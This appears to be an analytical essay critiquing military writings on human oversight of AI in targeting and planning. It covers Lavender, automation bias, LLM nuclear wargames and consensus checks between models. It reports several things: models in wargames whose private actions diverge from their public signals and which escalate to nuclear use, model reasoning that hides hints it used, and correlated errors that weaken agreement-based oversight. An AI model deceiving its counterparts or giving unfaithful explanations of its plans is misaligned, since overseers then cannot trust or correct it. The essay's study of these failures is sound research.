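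Hill and Gerras think that people in this position will seldom give up, because military culture discourages it, and that help will be scarce because everyone else is overloaded too. So they will improvise. The officer might approve recommendations in groups of three, which gives each one a minute. She might trust the AI and click "approve" without checking. Or she might change the system's settings without permission, so that it attacks vehicles automatically and requires her approval only for buildings. All three methods clear the queue, but they also hand decisions to the machine while a human officially remains in the loop. Her superiors, like Lucy's supervisor, may then conclude that the system can go faster.

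The damage can also spread to other units. Hill and Gerras draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small errors can set off large failures in complex systems with closely connected parts. If the officer gives some decisions a lower priority to buy time, she may delay another unit that is waiting for them.

The essay does not separate the problem of too many decisions from the problem of too little time for each one, though they have different remedies. At three minutes each, three officers could review all 60 recommendations an hour. But no number of officers can complete a three-minute review of a missile that will hit in 40 seconds. Hill and Gerras's case against relying on human judgment is convincing for the missile, and Directive 3000.09 has long made it easier to approve supervised autonomous weapons for that kind of defence. Their case is less convincing for attacks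 that an army plans hours ahead.

### What the Lavender officers described

As evidence that people already defer to machines in this way, Hill and Gerras cite Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. They quote two of the six Israeli intelligence officers whose testimony appears in Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*. One recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

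In Abraham's account, he was following procedure when he made only a quick check, whereas Hill and Gerras present him as someone who skipped established procedures under pressure. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 per cent belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For alleged junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, which could not catch a man Lavender had marked by mistake. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean it marked 3,700 by mistake.

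The other officer said that "the targets never end" and that another 36,000 were waiting. Hill and Gerras use this to show how many decisions the system created. In the original interview, the officer was explaining why nobody cared when a particular strike did not go ahead.

The army, not the enemy, set the pace. The officers said that their superiors shouted at them for more targets, and that when the list ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores. One officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. This is close to the improvisation Hill and Gerras predict, except that he was trying to speed up the targeting.

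The IDF, Israel's military, denies that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must verify each target independently. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, quoted by Abraham, in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check the officers' claims without access to the military's systems. If the officers told the truth, commanders chose to reduce human review so that they could attack more people. If the IDF's description is accurate, the case is not evidence of deference. Neither account describes people overwhelmed by a fast-moving enemy.

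Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI designed to weigh the risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person advised by an AI. One of Abraham's sources, who trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", gives this some support. But two officers said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. An autonomous weapon would also need such a figure, or some other rule for weighing lives, and its compassion would depend on the rule people chose.

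### Do people and AI do better together?

A month after the essays appeared, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT published an analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two combined. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

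This is good evidence that the conclusion of the HWAI argument does not follow from its premises. It also makes the two essays depend on each other more than Hill and Gerras suggest, because whether a human reviewer helps seems to depend largely on whether the human or the AI is better at the task. But few of the experiments resembled a war, and their AI systems are now several years old.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe more recent evidence from exercises at the War College. In July 2025 a team of officers in a war game asked an AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan because "The machine said it was okay". This is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system even when the evidence contradicts it. The players had half an hour to think,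 so a lack of time cannot fully explain the deference.

Earlier that month, students on a course for Army strategists had to draft a policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. They never considered Taiwan, and the AI they used, GPT-4o, did not prompt them to. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI, by its design, cannot reason about situations without precedent. The exercise only weakly supports that conclusion, because the students missed Taiwan too, the scenario did not mention it, and GPT-4o is far behind current models. Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal.

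Their remedy is for planners to think a problem through before consulting an AI, and to stop using it whenever they lose their grasp of the plan. In a War Room podcast, *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (Wilcox, Metcalf and Spahr, 2026), they accept that AI is good at processing data and speeding up staff work, but maintain that "it cannot assume the art of command". According to a reply to a listener on the podcast's page, an officer from abroad had a team of AI agents plan alongside a human team in an academic exercise, and the two produced broadly similar plans that differed in emphasis and detail. This result is awkward for their argument, though the reply does not show whether either plan would have worked.

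Hill and Gerras agree with Wilcox and Metcalf that people defer to machines, but they want to remove people from the decisions, while Wilcox and Metcalf want to train them. An experiment could help decide between the two proposals by giving the same decisions to trained officers with an AI, to untrained officers with an AI, and to the AI alone, first with plenty of time and then with very little.

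### Slower systems and narrower missions

Hill and Gerras treat the pace of war as fixed. The War Room page for part two of their December 2024 podcast with Spahr includes the line "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." That may be true of a battle between drone swarms, but it is much less obvious for a bombing campaign in which the attacker decides how many targets to hit each day.

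In the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, the Pentagon used an AI-powered program, the Maven Smart System, to identify top-priority targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, reported 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days and quoted the American commander as saying that a person always made the final decision. That is an average of about 21 strikes an hour. If each strike took one officer an hour to review, 21 officers on duty at a time could have reviewed them all. In practice more officers would be needed, because strikes come in waves and officers must also examine the targets they reject, but a large headquarters could probably supply them.

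More time would not help reviewers who had the wrong information. On the first day of that war, an American missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, many of them children. Outdated intelligence was the likely cause, according to GZERO Media, and there is no public evidence that AI was to blame. An officer with an hour to study the same intelligence might well have approved the strike.

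Commanders can narrow the mission when decisions cannot wait. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how an F/A-18's computer sets the aircraft's angle during a catapult launch from a Navy carrier. Under the flight manual, pilots stay "out of the loop" and watch, because a pilot who grabs the stick is more likely to crash. The computer has control for one short task whose goal everybody agrees on. A commander could similarly let a ship's guns fire by themselves at incoming missiles for an hour, within a set area, and still require a person to approve any attack on land. Overload is a good reason to remove the human from missile defense, but not from land attacks if the commander can add reviewers or slow the attacks down.

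### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that when many people share in a judgment, "everyone is responsible, and no one is". If an autonomous weapon killed a family because it mistook their car for a military vehicle, many people would have helped put the weapon there, but none of them would have approved the attack.

Hill and Gerras do not say in their three essays who should answer for such a killing. A reader commenting on the *Lucy* essay asked whether governments would use the machine as an excuse. The description of their December podcast lists human oversight as a topic and calls for openness about the role of AI in war, but being open about that role would not settle who is responsible.

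They do identify a weakness in the present arrangement. An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds is easy to blame but has almost no control over the result. Requiring her signature can protect the people who designed the process and set its pace, but dropping the requirement would not make them more accountable.

Kahn expects armed forces to write rules that hold commanders and operators responsible for accidents with autonomous weapons, as they already do when ships run aground. Such rules could end a commander's career after a wrongful killing. Punishing the commander as a criminal would be harder if he could not have foreseen the mistake. Horowitz raised this concern about robots that malfunction.

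An army could deal with part of this problem by requiring a named person to sign off, before the weapon is used, on its acceptable error rate, the number of bystanders it could kill, and where and when it could operate. Investigators could then start with the person who signed. If the Lavender officers' account is right, whoever accepted a 10 per cent error rate would have to answer for the men the system wrongly marked, along with the officer who had 20 seconds for each name.

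## September 2025: how commanders could trust AI plans they cannot understand

Hill and Dustin Blair, an Army officer at US Army Cyber Command, describe a problem in which an AI devises the strategy and a commander must carry it out without understanding why it should work. In the 2024 essays, the problem was that people struggled to keep up with machines' recommendations. Hill and Blair propose a solution from the artillery.

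Hill and Blair begin with Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 plan to take Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi, during the American Civil War. Grant planned to cut loose from his supply lines, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought Grant was walking into a trap but obeyed anyway, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect the best AI plans to look as wrong to commanders as Grant's looked to Sherman.

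But Sherman understood the plan. Although he thought it was too risky, he obeyed because he trusted Grant, who would share the danger and answer for the result. Hill and Blair also chose an example in which the gamble paid off. In 1777 the British general John Burgoyne cut his links with Canada, crossed the Hudson and surrendered his army at Saratoga about a month later, so a subordinate with Sherman's doubts would have been right about him.

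### Whether AI will out-think generals

Hill and Blair start from three premises: AI will out-think people in some complex domains, its most creative plans will be the hardest to understand, and it will be unable to give commanders its real reasons in time. Their evidence for the first premise comes from games. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, surpassed the best humans at chess, shogi and Go after hours of playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaStar mastered the video game StarCraft II with strategies that top players found bizarre.

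StarCraft is closer to war than Go is because players cannot see everything their opponent does. But both games have fixed rules and a clear winner, which war often lacks, so they support the premise only for problems where a computer can score the result.

Language models, which officers already consult about plans, have a mixed record in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

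The models bluffed and reasoned about their opponents' reputations. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further once the crisis turned nuclear. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 86 per cent for Claude. No model chose any of the eight options to concede something, even when it was losing.

Deadlines also changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline, while Claude's record fell from six wins in six games to two in six. This change is a problem for Hill and Blair's hope that commanders will learn to trust AI through experience. An officer who watched only the open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was cautious. Gemini made that mistake in two games with deadlines, citing GPT-5.2's habit of restraint just before a nuclear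 strike ended the game.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of such games causes much of the escalation. They ran three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, a few times each. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu like Payne's, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. But if the wording of the goal matters this much, a commander could mistake a plan that results from a badly worded order for a brilliant one.

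In another set of their games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the simulation. That looks like reciting history, the opposite of the creativity that Hill and Blair expect. But their premise is a forecast, and later models may do better.

### Strange plans and comforting explanations

AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol is the best-known example of baffling creativity. Experts first took it for a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Hill and Blair infer that the more creative a plan is, the harder it will be to understand at first. But a surprising plan can be easy to understand, as Grant's was, and a plan can also baffle a commander because it is bad. In Go, the players could find out whether the move was good by finishing the game.

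Hill and Blair compare an AI's explanation of its plan to the story of Santa Claus, which satisfies a child and accounts for the presents but is untrue. Research on language models partly supports them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which models often used a hint slipped into a question but left it out of their written reasoning. Other researchers found that models tend to describe their reasoning accurately when they need to write it out to reach the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained to reason at length described their reasoning much more faithfully than ordinary ones, though the researchers tested only one kind of hint. A model would presumably need to work through a campaign plan in writing, so Hill and Blair's claim that advanced AI is "inherently unexplainable" to commanders in real time goes beyond the evidence.

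A commander needs to know what must be true for an AI's plan to work, such as how much food the troops can carry and where the enemy is. He may not need the AI's real reasons for the plan, because his staff can check those conditions without knowing how the AI produced it. GPT-4o's plan at the War College in July 2025 ignored limits on resources, which this kind of check would have caught.

An explanation can contain a useful warning even if it leaves out the real reasons. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. A human commander who read that warning would have had a reason to stop. The premise is strongest when there is no time for checks, or when a plan depends on something nobody can check, such as whether an enemy government will back down.

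### The Taiwan workshop

In 2016 Hill wanted officers to study logic and the design of experiments. He and Blair now say that training people to be better sceptics of AI will not solve the problem. Asking questions takes time, they argue, and a trained sense of when to trust a machine may fail if its ideas are too far beyond human understanding. As evidence that scepticism slows decisions, they cite a study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, of a simulated Taiwan crisis. They say it found that "leaders hesitated to act on AI-generated recommendations".

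*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts talked through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The participants were not leaders, and their AI assistant was hypothetical. The experts wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended a course of action before they would rely on it.

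But the assistant did not exist, so nobody could have had experience with it, and Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that training and experience could decide whether AI helps or harms. They also think some delay could be worthwhile if the AI made leaders question their assumptions. Their other worry was that leaders would defer to the AI too much, and one expert compared having an AI in the room to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Hill and Blair mention none of this. The workshop does not show that training would be enough, but it also does not support the claim that training would be insufficient.

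### Two gates from the artillery

Hill and Blair think people supervising a fast AI will either approve everything or slow it to human speed. They propose two "calibration gates" that would work at machine speed and control what reaches the commander.

Calibration by consensus copies a safety check. Before an artillery mission, soldiers calculate the firing data independently, and the guns fire only if the results match within a set tolerance. With AI it would work like this:

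1. Several independently developed AIs, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, receive the same problem.
2. Each works out its own answer.
3. If the answers are close enough, the plan goes to the commander.

Calibration by disagreement copies the way gunners adjust their fire. They expect their first shells to miss, so an observer reports where the shells land and the gunners correct their aim until the shells land close enough for the battery to fire in earnest. Hill and Blair want officers to use conflicts between AI plans as gunners use those early misses. A conflict may reveal bad data, a hidden bias or a malfunction, so people investigate it and correct any problem before anyone acts.

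Hill and Blair do not define how closely two plans must match. Firing data are a few numbers, such as the direction and elevation of the gun, but two campaign plans might both include an attack from the south and still differ over the date, the size of the force and what to do if the attack fails. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and if another AI decides, somebody has to check that AI too.

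The consensus gate also depends on the AIs making different mistakes. Suppose three AIs answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, of cases. If instead a shared flaw misleads all three in 5 per cent of cases, and independent errors bring each AI's total to 10 per cent, all three are wrong together in about 5 per cent of cases.

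| | Independent errors | Shared flaw in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| AIs disagree | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

About one unanimous answer in 730 is wrong if the AIs' errors are independent, compared with about one in 17 if they share the flaw. The flaw also makes the AIs agree more often, so the gate could seem to work better even though it is much less reliable.

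### How often current models are wrong together

Current language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while random guesses would have matched one time in three. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

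*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two responses to a prompt and was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong in 64 per cent of cases, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, whereas three equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 98 per cent.

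Hossain and colleagues convert such results into an equivalent number of independent judges using the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Here *r* was 0.56, so the three models provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges (3/(1 + 2 × 0.56)).

Using models from different companies helped little. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones helped more, raising the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the vote of all 11 was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than the vote of the three models above. On a separate test about safety the 11 did better than the three, so the value of adding weaker models depends on the task.

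The assumption that all the AIs fail together in 5 per cent of cases is also plausible. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed the same 17 problems out of 330, or 5.2 per cent. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models gave only 2.3 per cent, so an army that tested its AIs two at a time could badly underestimate the risk. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

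Forecasting real events is closer to a commander's problem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions whose answers were already known, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, which is more telling. These models are now old, but the results for newer ones give little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

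An army could not solve this problem by running one AI many times and checking whether its answers agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined repeated answers to difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of its attempts, that answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. Across the models Ding tested, agreement was still some evidence of correctness, but it was weak.

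None of these researchers tested military plans, but in war the AIs would also share errors from another source, because they would probably rely on much of the same intelligence. If an old database listed a school as a military building, three excellent AIs could all approve a strike on it. They could also all overlook the same options. A consensus gate built from the three models in Payne's games would never have sent the commander a plan that included a concession.

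### Where the comparison with artillery breaks down

Hill and Blair want commanders to benefit from plans as original as Grant's, but requiring consensus would have stopped Grant's plan, because Sherman looked at the same problem and disagreed with him. Likewise, if only one AI in a group is creative enough to find the winning plan, the others will outvote it.

This happens on ordinary questions too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which 98.4 per cent of questions got a right answer from at least one model. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

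Under Hill and Blair's scheme, disagreement would at least bring the original plan to a person's attention. For simple, repeated decisions, this could save a lot of work. The overloaded officer in the earlier example received 60 strike recommendations an hour and could review 20. If three AIs with independent errors disagreed on 27 per cent of them, she would have about 16 to review and could keep up, provided these harder cases still took three minutes each.

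But campaign plans can vary in so many ways that close agreement may be rare. A commander would then usually have to choose between several plans that, on Hill and Blair's own premises, nobody can properly explain. He would again have to decide whether to trust a plan he could not understand, and the enemy could act while he investigated.

The comparison with adjusting fire has a deeper flaw. An observer sees how far a shell lands from the target, but when AIs disagree, officers learn only that at least one plan is probably worse than another, not which one or by how much. If all the AIs make the same mistake, officers get no warning.

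The result of a strategy may also come too late to correct it. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) points out that even when the result is known, a plan may have failed despite being the best one available, or succeeded for reasons its makers did not understand.

The Army could test the gates before relying on them by giving the AIs problems with known answers, planting the same false report in the data they all receive, and counting how many flawed plans pass. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that models share. Hill and Blair call for rigorous calibration but do not specify a failure rate at which commanders should abandon the gates.

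### What makes officers trust AI

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what makes American officers trust AI. In October 2023 he surveyed senior officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. He randomly varied nine features of the technology. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

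| Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

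The officers surveyed cared about results, as Hill and Blair would expect, but they also cared about human control and outside regulation. Hill and Blair warn commanders that if they reject AI plans, an enemy that uses AI may beat them. That fear may persuade officers to use AI, but those surveyed did not clearly trust it more when China or Russia had adopted the same technology.

The experiment does not test the calibration gates, because Lushenko did not vary whether the AI could explain itself or whether several AIs agreed. He presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers read descriptions of technology in use on the battlefield. Those descriptions included the number of civilian deaths, which had the largest effect on trust. A commander deciding whether to follow an AI's plan would not yet know that number. The survey also measured how much officers trusted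 AI, so it cannot show whether their trust was justified.

Pfaff, who directs a research department at the War College, thinks officers should judge an AI's plan by the "fit" of the whole system of people, machines, data and procedures, not by whether the AI is reliable. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. Identifying an enemy vehicle is a puzzle, so officers can check the AI's answer later and retrain it. Predicting what an enemy will do is a mystery, so they would keep asking whether the system gives them an accurate and readable picture, whether its explanations are plausible in the circumstances, and whether it changes when events prove it wrong.

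Pfaff also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This could happen with the gates, since a commander who had seen 50 agreed plans succeed would be unlikely to examine the 51st closely.

Pfaff's own approach has no clear threshold for when a system fits well enough to use, and it takes time that Hill and Blair believe commanders will not have. It also relies on learning from failure. Pfaff writes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive, but in a nuclear crisis a commander's first mistake may be fatal.

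The gates make the most sense for puzzles, such as how many ships an operation needs or whether a bridge can carry a tank. These have right answers that independent calculations can converge on, and engineers can measure in peacetime how often the AIs get the same problem wrong. Whether to risk an army as Grant did is a mystery in Pfaff's sense, and he would leave that judgment to people.
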